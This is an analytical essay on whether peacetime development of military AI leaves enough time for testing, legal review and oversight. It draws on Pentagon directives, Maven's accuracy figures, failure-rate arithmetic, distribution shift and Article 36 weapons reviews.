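# Does peacetime development of military AI leave time for testing and oversight before a crisis?

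## The claim and the terms it depends on

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, steer weapons and advise commanders. Governments have discussed the most autonomous of these systems at the United Nations for more than a decade. Part of the wider debate is about when, or whether, new systems are checked.

For example, two countries might use the same drone software to identify armoured vehicles in camera images. In the first, engineers spend two years on it before any war. They fly the drone over ranges in summer and in snow, ordinary soldiers operate it in exercises, and military lawyers see the error rates before the army buys a thousand. In the second, the software goes to the front a few weeks after the fighting starts, before the army knows how often it is wrong, and crews learn in combat what it mistakes for a tank.

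Some writers on military ethics and policy hold that peace gives states the chance to build AI weapons with enough time for testing and oversight. Others think these weapons are usually built without that time. Both positions depend on terms that officials, companies and journalists use loosely.

### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the 2023 directive that covers these weapons from design to use. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably meets that definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's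 *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the definition depends on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. So a drone far more advanced than the Harpy is not autonomous if it waits for a human to choose its target. A weapon whose operator can watch and halt it is still autonomous, because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that a human has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. The US definition also lets the operator select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, which can make it unclear whether a human selected a given target. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm may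 now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to maintain that a human selected them.

An AI decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions, while a person decides on the attack. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for intelligence and targeting, is an example. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software able to choose targets and direct weapons should count as an autonomous weapon system, because the lethal decision happens in the software rather than in the weapon it directs. They have a point about where the decision happens, but the separate name is useful as long as a person really does decide on each attack.

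A change in operating procedure can also move the same machine from one category to another. The Altius, a drone sold by the American arms company Anduril, can execute a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That makes it semi-autonomous in use. Russia's V2U drone is hard to classify because the evidence is inconsistent. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025. The CSIS analysts write in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U is best treated as probably autonomous.

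The American wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

### Testing, fielding and legal review

Testing, as the word is used here, means all the work of measuring whether a system does what people intend, from laboratory trials to exercises. Official texts say TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification in this sense asks whether the product meets its specification, and validation asks whether the specification was the right one for the user. A recogniser could pass the one and fail the other: it finds nearly every tank in the agreed set of pictures, when what the unit needed was something that could tell a tank from a tractor. (Verification of an agreement is an unrelated activity, in which states check that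 others are keeping a treaty.)

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, cite a Pentagon proposal that divides testing into four types. Testers examine the algorithm alone, then the human and the machine together, then the integrated system, and finally run an operational test, in which ordinary military users try the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. An operational test needs troops, ranges and somebody to play the enemy, and it provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, such as whether a tired operator believes a wrong answer on the screen.

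Fielding means giving a system to units for real use. Before fielding a new weapon, a state should conduct a legal review to check that its forces can use it under the law of armed conflict, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. For some autonomous weapons, US policy adds a senior review by top Pentagon officials. That review can be skipped through a waiver, an official decision to forgo a required test or review, when the military need is urgent.

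Testing of military AI mostly has no end point. Some models keep learning during use, so each update may in effect produce a new weapon. Others stay fixed while the conditions around them change. In either case, somebody has to decide how much change requires retesting.

### The grades between peace and war

On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare as part of what he called "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history". The United States was then seven months into a war with Iran, as Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reported. "Peacetime" is an odd word for this, but it makes some sense because the ranges where American engineers test drones were not under attack. Its use here shows that the word covers several conditions, which put different pressures on a test programme.

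| Condition | What marks it | Pressure on a test programme |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Planners expect no particular enemy | No deadline, but few people fighting for the budget either |
| Rivalry without fighting | States arm with each other in mind | The rival's supposed progress sets the pace |
| Limited war abroad | Part of the force fights; the state's existence is not at stake | Some units gather combat data; the war competes for equipment and staff |
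| Acute crisis | War may start within days or weeks | Commanders want whatever is on the shelf |
| War for survival | Defeat could end the state or cost it much of its territory | Leaders weigh a half-tested weapon against defeat, not against a better-tested weapon |

The United States is in two of these conditions at once. One is a limited, though not small, war abroad, against Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon unravelled. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that talks were still deadlocked on 1 December. Fighting over the Strait of Hormuz has reached its highest intensity since the summer. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates* (Swan, Schmitt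 and Bergman) reports American air strikes almost every other day and the loss of 69 large US drones since February. It also reports that Iranian officials privately do not want to restart an all-out war.

The United States and China are rivals but are not at war. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes how the two countries lead the development of advanced AI and quarrel over policy and industry practice.

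Russia is hard to place on the scale. Ukraine is fighting for survival, while Russia is fighting on its neighbour's land and could stop without ceasing to exist. But according to the same report, drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, and a war on that scale is not "limited" in any useful sense. Russia's case belongs somewhere between the third and fifth rows of the table.

None of the three powers that matter most here is in a state of calm, so a claim that held only in calm would not currently apply to them. The claim should instead be examined under conditions of rivalry and limited war. Even within one country, the answer can differ by weapon. There is less time to test and oversee a drone that the US Navy wants in the Strait of Hormuz next month than a system meant for the Pacific in 2030.

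### The claim

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher, and Mitt Regan, a legal scholar, have given the peacetime claim its most careful moral basis. They work within the just war tradition, which has long asked when a state may go to war and how it may fight. A newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, asks how a state may prepare. In Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, the answer starts from the premise that a state may keep an army, and may invest in AI for it, because it has people to protect. But it must prepare in ways that make unjust wars and unjust killing less likely. (Their "AI-enabled weapons" include decision support, so the argument covers all three kinds of system.)

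The next step depends on two features of current AI. The systems are brittle, meaning that they fail outside the circumstances for which engineers trained them, and operators may not notice when that happens. They are also opaque, meaning that they often give no explanation an operator can follow. A state that fields such a system too early risks killing civilians or its own soldiers. It also risks starting or widening a war, because an adversary who sees the machine act cannot tell whether anyone meant it to. The two authors derive two duties from these risks. A state must test rigorously and complete a legal review before fielding a system. It must also avoid developing these weapons in a way that sets off a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations make others feel less safe and prompt them to arm. In this case, the others would arm by fielding systems they had not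 tested properly.

They use "rigorous" in a fairly specific sense. Testers should define an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which they expect the system to behave as intended, and should repeat at least part of the work when the system moves to a new environment. Lawyers should work alongside them, because a legal requirement such as telling soldiers from civilians has to go into the technical specification. Testers should also compare the system with a human or a simpler machine doing the same job, which may show that the AI is not worth having. A force should then field the system gradually. It might certify only some functions and go on testing the rest, or expand in steps what the machine may do unsupervised, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor. It might also run "shadow" tests, in which the software records what it would have done but cannot act.

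The strongest form of the peacetime claim is that testing and oversight are slow, and that a country can do them well in years without a major war but not while it is fighting for survival. A force that uses those years enters a crisis knowing where its systems fail, with approved systems in stock and less reason to improvise. Its government has had time to exchange information with rivals about how each side tests, and perhaps to agree on limits. States don't have to be unusually virtuous to do this work. Regan and Davidovic observe that they ordinarily have their own incentive to review such weapons, because they want to control what they field.

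If the two authors are right, they have established a duty, but not that states will have the time to meet it or will choose to. They expect the security dilemma to weaken the incentive. They prefer data from real conditions for the riskiest systems, but some of those conditions exist only in war when the system is a weapon, and they concede that nobody can fully replicate the conditions of war before fielding.

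### The rival claim

The rival claim, which starts from a similar difficulty, is that only war brings such systems into use on any scale. On this view, a peacetime army has no daily evidence of what works and sees no harm from delay, so it writes ambitious requirements and holds demonstrations. In wartime, users need the systems immediately and will tolerate their faults.

Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, fits this account well. CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande trace it to a digital map that volunteers made in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas, where fighting was already under way. It then grew "as the war demanded", adding tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. Russian drone units got their own software through similar pressure from the front, and Moscow effectively shelved a command system it had pursued from the top down for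 twenty years. Bondar and Mande still want the United States to experiment in its own exercises now, before the next conflict forces it to. Their history supports the rival claim, but their advice assumes that the claim need not always hold.

A looser version of the claim is that war *or rivalry* leads militaries to adopt the systems. US officials have said that they may have to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 cites adversaries' advances in AI as one reason American forces may need "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This version is more plausible and also closer to the peacetime claim, since China and the United States are already rivals. Both sides can agree that militaries will adopt the systems during a rivalry, but they disagree about whether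 testing and oversight will accompany them.

The rival claim usually adds that forces cut safeguards when they hurry. That is a separate claim, because an army could rush a system to the front and measure its performance closely there. Hegseth's plan for the new command is to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). On the definition above, combat counts as testing only if somebody records how often the system did what its users intended.

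### Four conditions

For the peacetime claim to hold, four things have to be true together:

1. There is enough time before the system is needed.
2. The people in charge use that time for testing.
3. The results hold in combat.
4. The safeguards survive a crisis.

The claim depends on all four, so a critic needs to show only that one of them regularly fails. The four are distinct, as the drone example from the beginning illustrates.

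Suppose war comes eight months into the two-year programme, and the engineers have wasted none of that time. At the front, the software performs just as the finished trials predicted for open ground in daylight, and the general staff forbids its use anywhere else. The army has to fight without it in towns and at night because there was no time to test it in those conditions.

The same army could also have ten years of peace and spend them on airframes, batteries and a factory, testing the software only once, in a demonstration against parked tanks on a clear day. It would have had time for more testing and not used it. The demonstration's result would still hold in war, because the drone would find parked tanks on clear days, and no minister would have waived a requirement, because the rules required only the demonstration.

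In another version, the army completes two years of careful trials, all on dry grassland. The war starts in January, in wooded hills, and the enemy hangs netting and branches on its vehicles. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Davidovic and Regan mention a milder form, in which an object-recognition model works very well in one climate or region and poorly in another for reasons nobody anticipated. The army's operators confirm every target, as the approved procedure requires, but they see a poor picture with a misleading label and still approve the wrong ones.

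Finally, suppose the trials did cover snow, woods and netting, and their error rates were accurate. The testers found that the software mistakes ambulances for army trucks at dusk, so the army requires an operator to confirm each target. In the first week of the crisis, the enemy jams the radio link, operators can no longer confirm targets, and the defence minister signs a waiver that lets the drones attack without confirmation. At dusk the drones mistake ambulances for army trucks, as they did in the trials.

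## How military AI is tested and how long it takes

To measure how often a drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks at dusk, testers need to run a great many trials with ambulances at dusk. They usually gather such evidence in six stages: tests of the data and the model, simulation, integration with the hardware, developmental trials, operational tests with soldiers, and monitoring after fielding. These stages overlap in AI programmes, whereas in older weapons programmes one stage mostly had to finish before the next began. A team that retrains its AI model has to go back to the first stage.

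### The six stages

Model tests need only a computer and a large collection of images that people have labelled. Engineers train the model on most of the images, then check its labels on the withheld images to calculate an error rate for each kind of object. For Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that finds objects in drone and satellite imagery, one developer's tools cut the evaluation of a model from months to hours, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). But the withheld images come from the same collection as the training images. If nobody photographed an ambulance at dusk, even a perfect score doesn't show that the model can recognise one. The test also doesn't cover the aircraft or the operator.

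In simulation, engineers can test how the model acts as well as what it detects. They supply mathematical models of the drone, its sensors, the terrain, the weather and the enemy, and get thousands of cheap runs, including some too dangerous to stage, but they learn nothing about factors they forgot to model. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation but stopped performing as well in a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The program might still have won a real dogfight, but the simulator did not model which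 manoeuvres a pilot would tolerate.

Integration moves the model from a laboratory computer to the small processor, camera and battery of a real weapon, where engineers measure its speed and accuracy again. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Steckler (2026), reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026) that the Pentagon adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and trained them on a huge amount of data about Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but the effort partly failed because they arrived late and were hard to fit to several kinds of drone. Even a successful integration test covers only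 one system at a time. CNAS (2025) pointed out that engineers have to program autonomous systems in advance to coordinate, even when rival companies built them, whereas pilots from different units can talk to each other and improvise.

In developmental trials, engineers and test crews run the complete prototype on an instrumented range and list the contract requirements it meets and the faults to fix. The trial won't reveal whether the requirements themselves are wrong. That is a serious problem with AI, since testers often don't know what to test against once a model is part of a larger weapon, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023).

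Operational tests, with ordinary soldiers and a mock enemy, show whether a unit can do its job with the system and whether the system would survive. They are expensive, so testers do few runs. Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021) described how, in October 2021, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps planned to have F-35 jets drop two live bombs on range targets that an AI tool had picked out of satellite photographs. Dropping two bombs can show that the process from photograph to explosion works, but it provides almost no information about how often that process would go wrong.

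After a system is fielded, engineers review recordings from real missions for signs that performance has slipped, and they collect new examples for training. During Maven's first deployment to Somalia, for example, the software assessed each video frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The project team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and together they tuned details such as whether to mark a person with an outline or with a blob that might hide a weapon on his shoulder. Manson tells the story in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) and says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Monitoring misses errors that nobody notices. If the software labels a truck as a tank and a missile destroys it, the log may record a destroyed tank and never be corrected.

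Published times for completing these stages vary greatly. The Maven figure below comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, and the others come from Steckler.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD, a US missile defence system | First tests to first fielding | 13 years (1995–2008) |
| MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter | First flight to clearance for operations | 6 years (2013–2019) |
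| Ukrainian unmanned systems before 2022 | Testing and approval | 1–2 years on average |
| LUCAS, a cheap US attack drone | Contract to combat | Less than a year (from summer 2025) |
| Maven's first algorithm | Development before deployment to the Middle East | 6 months |
| Ukrainian unmanned systems since the invasion | Testing and approval | As little as 2 weeks |

Testing accounts for only part of the long development times. THAAD failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame, so in that case haste caused some of the delay. A long programme also did not guarantee a good result. The Navy grounded the Fire Scout for months after accidents in 2020 and decided to get rid of it in 2024.

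### The arithmetic of rare failures

A Pentagon testing official and the National Academies committee both asked how much testing is enough. For a single kind of failure, such as attacking an ambulance, part of the answer can be calculated.

Suppose the drone makes the mistake with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no mistakes want to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

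*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Days at 20 trials a day | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Less than 1 | 78% |
| 60 | 3 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 15 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.37% |
| 2,995 | 150 | 0.1% |

If both of the Army's bombs had hit the right targets, that result alone would not have ruled out a failure rate of three in four. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 2,995 trials without a failure, or 150 days at 20 a day. A single failure along the way raises the total to about 4,740 trials, or 237 days. Even a drone that errs only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of at least one error in 2,995.

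Armies now use so many drones that even a standard of 1 in 1,000 could allow frequent mistakes. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 a day, according to Steckler. Nearly all of them depend on human pilots, but an autonomous fleet of that size with that error rate would make about nine such mistakes a day.

Suppose the developer changes the software after 40 test days. The 800 completed trials support a bound of only about 0.37%, nearly four times the target, and they were run on a version the army no longer plans to use. If the testers restart the count and stop on day 150 as planned, they will have 2,200 trials of the new version and a bound of 0.14%. They would have to continue until day 190 to reach 1 in 1,000. If the developer sends an update every 40 days, the testers can never establish a bound below about 0.37% for any version.

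An army can shorten testing by using more drones and ranges. With ten of each, 2,995 trials take 15 days. But the formula assumes the trials are independent, and 20 passes over the same trucks in the same field on one afternoon provide less evidence than 20 independent trials. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. An army that wants the same assurance separately for open ground, snow, woods and towns needs four sets of trials, which would take 599 days at the original pace.

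Simulation can supply millions of runs, and for some failures it is the only practical way to get enough runs. The resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator, so for real tests it is only as reliable as the evidence that the simulator matches the test range.

### When old results carry over

Repeating every test after each update would often be wasteful. For example, a new colour scheme for the operator's map doesn't affect how the drone distinguishes a truck from an ambulance, so testers can keep the results of the 800 recognition trials and check only whether operators misread the map.

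When engineers retrain a model with added pictures of snow, they may alter the numbers it uses on every image, including those of desert. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in civilian research on self-driving cars, in which fixing one fault creates another. Researchers trained vehicles on crash data, and the vehicles learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more often. Conventional software has similar trouble. The THAAD missile defense system failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

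The National Academies committee expected the amount of retesting to depend on the scope of the update, with later versions usually needing less. But for systems that can kill or that lead directly to killing, it agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that every substantive update needs its own short operational test, a "mini-OT", before troops get it. This test could be run in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the actual system. After retraining, engineers should also repeat old tests, known as regression tests, to check that nothing has got worse.

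Whether a change is "substantive" is hard to judge under that rule, because the developer who wants to ship the update also knows most about what changed. One fairly easy check is to replay the camera recordings from the 800 old trials through the new version. If it gives the same answer every time, the testers have a reasonable case for adding the 800 to the 2,200 new trials, and they finish on day 150 after all. If any answers differ, they should find out why before adding the old trials. Replay works less well when the drone steers by what it recognizes, because a different answer early in the flight would have pointed the camera somewhere else.

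### Why peacetime results may not hold in war

All of these figures hold only if the trials resemble the war. Maven ran into distribution shift in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The programme was nearly five years old, but its AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", as Manson put it in Bateman and Manson. American staff gathered more satellite images, pressed their suppliers for better algorithms and retrained them overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. The system then began to find things, though retraining overnight leaves no time for 2,995 trials. Nearly five years of peacetime development had not prepared the software for a war in eastern Europe, but it had put in place the team and suppliers who fixed it quickly.

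An enemy looks for ways to fool the software and repeats the ones that work. A mistake that occurred once in a thousand trials can become the usual result once the enemy learns how to cause it. US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both armies use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat, and China is reportedly training soldiers to exploit weaknesses in an opponent's algorithms, according to Steckler. Testers can prepare by hiring a red team, people whose job is to defeat the system. A red team is good at finding failures, but testers can't use its results to work out how often the system would fail in war, because nobody knows how the team's ingenuity compares with the enemy's.

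Testers also lack data. The self-driving car company Waymo has a dataset of more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. No army has comparable data for a war that hasn't started, and a rival has good reason to hide its newest equipment and how it would use it, so testers make do with old imagery and mock-ups. Some of the shortage is the military's own doing, and peacetime would be a good time to fix that part. A US Navy technology officer said that the service captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts left the rights with the vendor.

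Tests may also miss how users behave in combat, where they can trust a system too little or too much. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. Patriot crews trusted their system too much when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that AI-assisted targeting now moves so fast that users are losing the ability to cross-check it. A rested operator who knows that an exercise is only a test and that nobody will die may show neither fault. Faster and more tiring exercises would help, though testers can't reproduce the fear people feel in combat.

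### Maven against human analysts

The most recent public figures on Maven's accuracy come from 2024. In evaluations with the 18th Airborne Corps, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry use the comparison to argue that the Pentagon doesn't measure what it fields. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the training data was skewed towards deserts and that the success rate fell in other environments.

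The design's one real strength is that it compared Maven with people doing the same job, which gives the 60% a baseline. But the published versions of the result omit the number and kinds of objects and the time each side had. A gap of 24 points would be unlikely to arise by chance if Maven and the analysts had each judged 50 objects, but it plausibly could if they had each judged 20. It is also unclear whether 60% means that Maven found 60 of every 100 real objects or that 60 of every 100 labels were right. The second figure matters much more to someone like an ambulance driver, whose vehicle could be mislabelled as a target.

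An accuracy percentage means little without a description of the test. Trajectory Magazine reported that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials, in the programme's first months. That algorithm picked out people, vehicles and types of building in video from one kind of drone. Identifying military equipment from space is probably harder, so a lower score on that task wouldn't mean the system had got worse.

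The 2024 comparison also tested software against people, although soldiers use the two together. Software that is right 60% of the time may still be useful if it searches far more ground than people can and an analyst checks each result properly. The 18th Airborne Corps had plenty of experience with this combination, having developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents that work as a success, but the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, still gave the system only a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Developing a system with its users reveals faults early, but it also means that the people who judge the system helped to build it.

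The software has changed since 2024, notably with the addition of large language models. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that outsiders cannot tell whether the gap with human analysts has closed, widened or reversed. The 60% figure is therefore poor evidence of Maven's accuracy in the war with Iran, though it suggests that the Pentagon had no public, independent measurement less than two years old when the war began.

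### Security authorisation

Before software, including a finished AI model, can run on a Pentagon network, officials must grant it an authority to operate. This certifies that the software won't expose the network to unacceptable cybersecurity risk, but it doesn't measure a model's accuracy. A single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a time under six months, though they don't give the number of respondents. Offices are supposed to be able to accept each other's authorisations, but in practice they often repeat the whole review. The Pentagon's own computing facilities also need accreditation, which takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems.

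Capability testers check whether a system does what the vendor claims, in which conditions, and how it fails. A model could pass the security review and still mistake every ambulance for a truck, or it could be highly accurate and still give an intruder a way into the network. A two-year programme may contain 18 months of security paperwork and one week of trials, so its length alone does not show that the system was tested carefully.

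Security reviewers examine a fixed configuration, so if the vendor replaces the model every few months, the version they approve may be obsolete by the time they sign off. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional accreditation the default for such models, followed by continuous monitoring, but only if a separate, independent test of capability stayed in place however fast the security check became. This seems right, since the weeks saved on the security review could go to trials. However, nothing in the proposal stops a hurried official from shortening the trials as well.

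### Proposals for better testing

The Pentagon's developmental-test office held workshops on autonomous systems in 2015, 2019 and 2022, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*. Yet in 2023 the National Academies found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI.

The committee attributed much of this to a lack of authority and money. It recommended that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian as a champion for AI testing, with the power to make changes across the service. It also called for much more investment in testing than before, and for designers, testers and users to work together continuously instead of handing the system from one group to the next.

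CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that operators work with developers early, when changes are cheap, which might have prevented some of the problems in DARPA's dogfighting program. It also recommends that the Pentagon give contractors and testers a common set of validated simulation tools, so that each program doesn't have to build its own. Testers should revise their measures of success as they learn which ones predict performance in the field. The paper also recommends that safety rules for test ranges account for the fact that an unmanned aircraft has no pilot who could die in a crash. That change could raise the number of trials a day, on which the calculation above depends.

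CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on in an unofficial dialogue lasting nearly two years. Under these practices, a test plan should explain how the testers will validate their simulations, especially where they expect an enemy to deceive the system. It should also name the catastrophic errors that could occur and set out how to prevent or detect them. Before a force moves a system to a new setting, it should identify the new hazards and deal with them.

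Steckler, at Carnegie, wants dedicated red teams, larger simulation facilities and test ranges, and places where ordinary units can fly and crash drones. Most American training areas can't support such flying. He would also let soldiers report failing equipment anonymously, in part because he served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to a pairing of helicopters and drones that didn't work.

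Kane and Chaudhry worry most about who tests military AI. The Pentagon relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks, and its operational test office has lost much of its staff. They propose independent test centres at universities and federally funded laboratories, which would compare each new version with human analysts on classified data and measure how carefully operators check its output at wartime speed. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but vendors who test their own products have a clear conflict of interest regardless of Chaudhry's affiliation.

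Wallin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon could get bogged down if it tested AI for personnel paperwork the same way it tests a weapon. More testing of every system would take test ranges and specialists away from the systems that most need them.

### Whether testing after fielding can replace testing before it

One counterargument is that an army learns more from a month of use than from a year on a test range, so it should field systems early and test them continuously. Ukraine is the main example. Its drones are cheap and plentiful, so abandoning a bad one costs little. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler, who accepts that field testing by users may be enough for cheap systems with narrow functions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that wartime updates will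 come within hours or days and that units will have to do some of the testing themselves. He suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that specially qualified soldiers might do it.

The argument is strong when a failure means losing only a drone. Real missions expose drones to snow, jamming and the enemy's latest tactics, and a force that flies a thousand sorties a day passes 2,995 in three days. Tests before fielding can miss problems that appear immediately at the front. The American Switchblade drone performed poorly in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for such heavy electronic jamming, according to Steckler.

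The argument for field testing is much weaker for errors such as hitting an ambulance. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, an army that relies on 3,000 real attacks to discover it should expect to hit about three ambulances. Shadow tests avoid those strikes, so a force could use them for the most dangerous functions while it fields the safer ones. Steckler excludes complex systems from his argument for field testing. Shanahan was interested in testing by units but warned that rushing systems into the field for fear of losing to China would be risky.

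Monitoring also depends on equipment and people. Analysts have to establish what each target was, often from wreckage behind enemy lines. The drone has to record its sensor data and get the recording home. Many commercial tools for updating AI need a constant fast connection, which the National Academies committee expected to fail in most Air Force operations, especially in a crisis. An army that intends to do part of its testing after fielding therefore has to prepare before the war starts by installing the recorders, training the analysts and arranging to retrain the AI near the front.

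## Approval before fielding and how it is waived or shortened

Trials may show that a drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks, but that finding protects people only if an official must consider it before soldiers get the drone. In the United States, the legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, the senior review are meant to ensure that an official does. Officials can waive the senior review, and since 2025 they have shortened or weakened several related checks.

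### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty starts with study and development, legal review should begin long before the weapon is finished.

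The lawyers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for lasers designed to blind. They also ask whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, but for the drone the answer depends on the trials. If the drone mistakes ambulances for trucks only at dusk, the lawyers might approve it for daylight, or for places where no ambulance is likely to be. They assess the weapon's expected use in general, so a commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful.

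Article 36 sets no procedure, deadline or maximum error rate. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to tell anyone the result. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a minority have disclosed that they review weapons regularly.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the United States. The Pentagon instead requires legal reviews under its own rules. The rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers modifications as well as purchases, so retraining a drone may require a new legal review.

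### Which weapons need the senior review

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have claimed it does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't have to mean manual control. A commander who knows how a drone behaves and decides when and where to release it may be exercising enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual targets.

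A US Army drone that flew to a valley, searched for armoured vehicles and attacked any it found would be autonomous under the directive, because an operator's order to attack "tanks" in general is too broad to count as selecting a target. The drone would need the senior review unless one of four exemptions applied. Fairly small changes in its design or purpose could alter whether it needed that review.

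| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks each vehicle and the drone steers itself there | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| It searches a valley and attacks any armoured vehicle | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| It has both modes, and the army intends to use both | Yes | The autonomous mode brings the whole weapon under review |
| It is capable of both, but the army intends only operator-selected attacks | No | The exemption depends on intended use |
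| It defends a staffed base against a mass drone attack, and an operator can stop it | No | Exempt as supervised defence against objects |
| It defends an uncrewed vehicle in the field, and an operator can stop it | No | Exempt on similar grounds |
| It only jams the electronics of vehicles | No | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| It is unarmed and sends suggested targets to a headquarters | No | The directive does not cover unarmed systems |

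The exemption for defending bases and ships is reasonable because operators can't approve each shot if fifty missiles arrive within a minute. It covers only firing at objects, so a gun that fired by itself at people climbing the fence would need the review.

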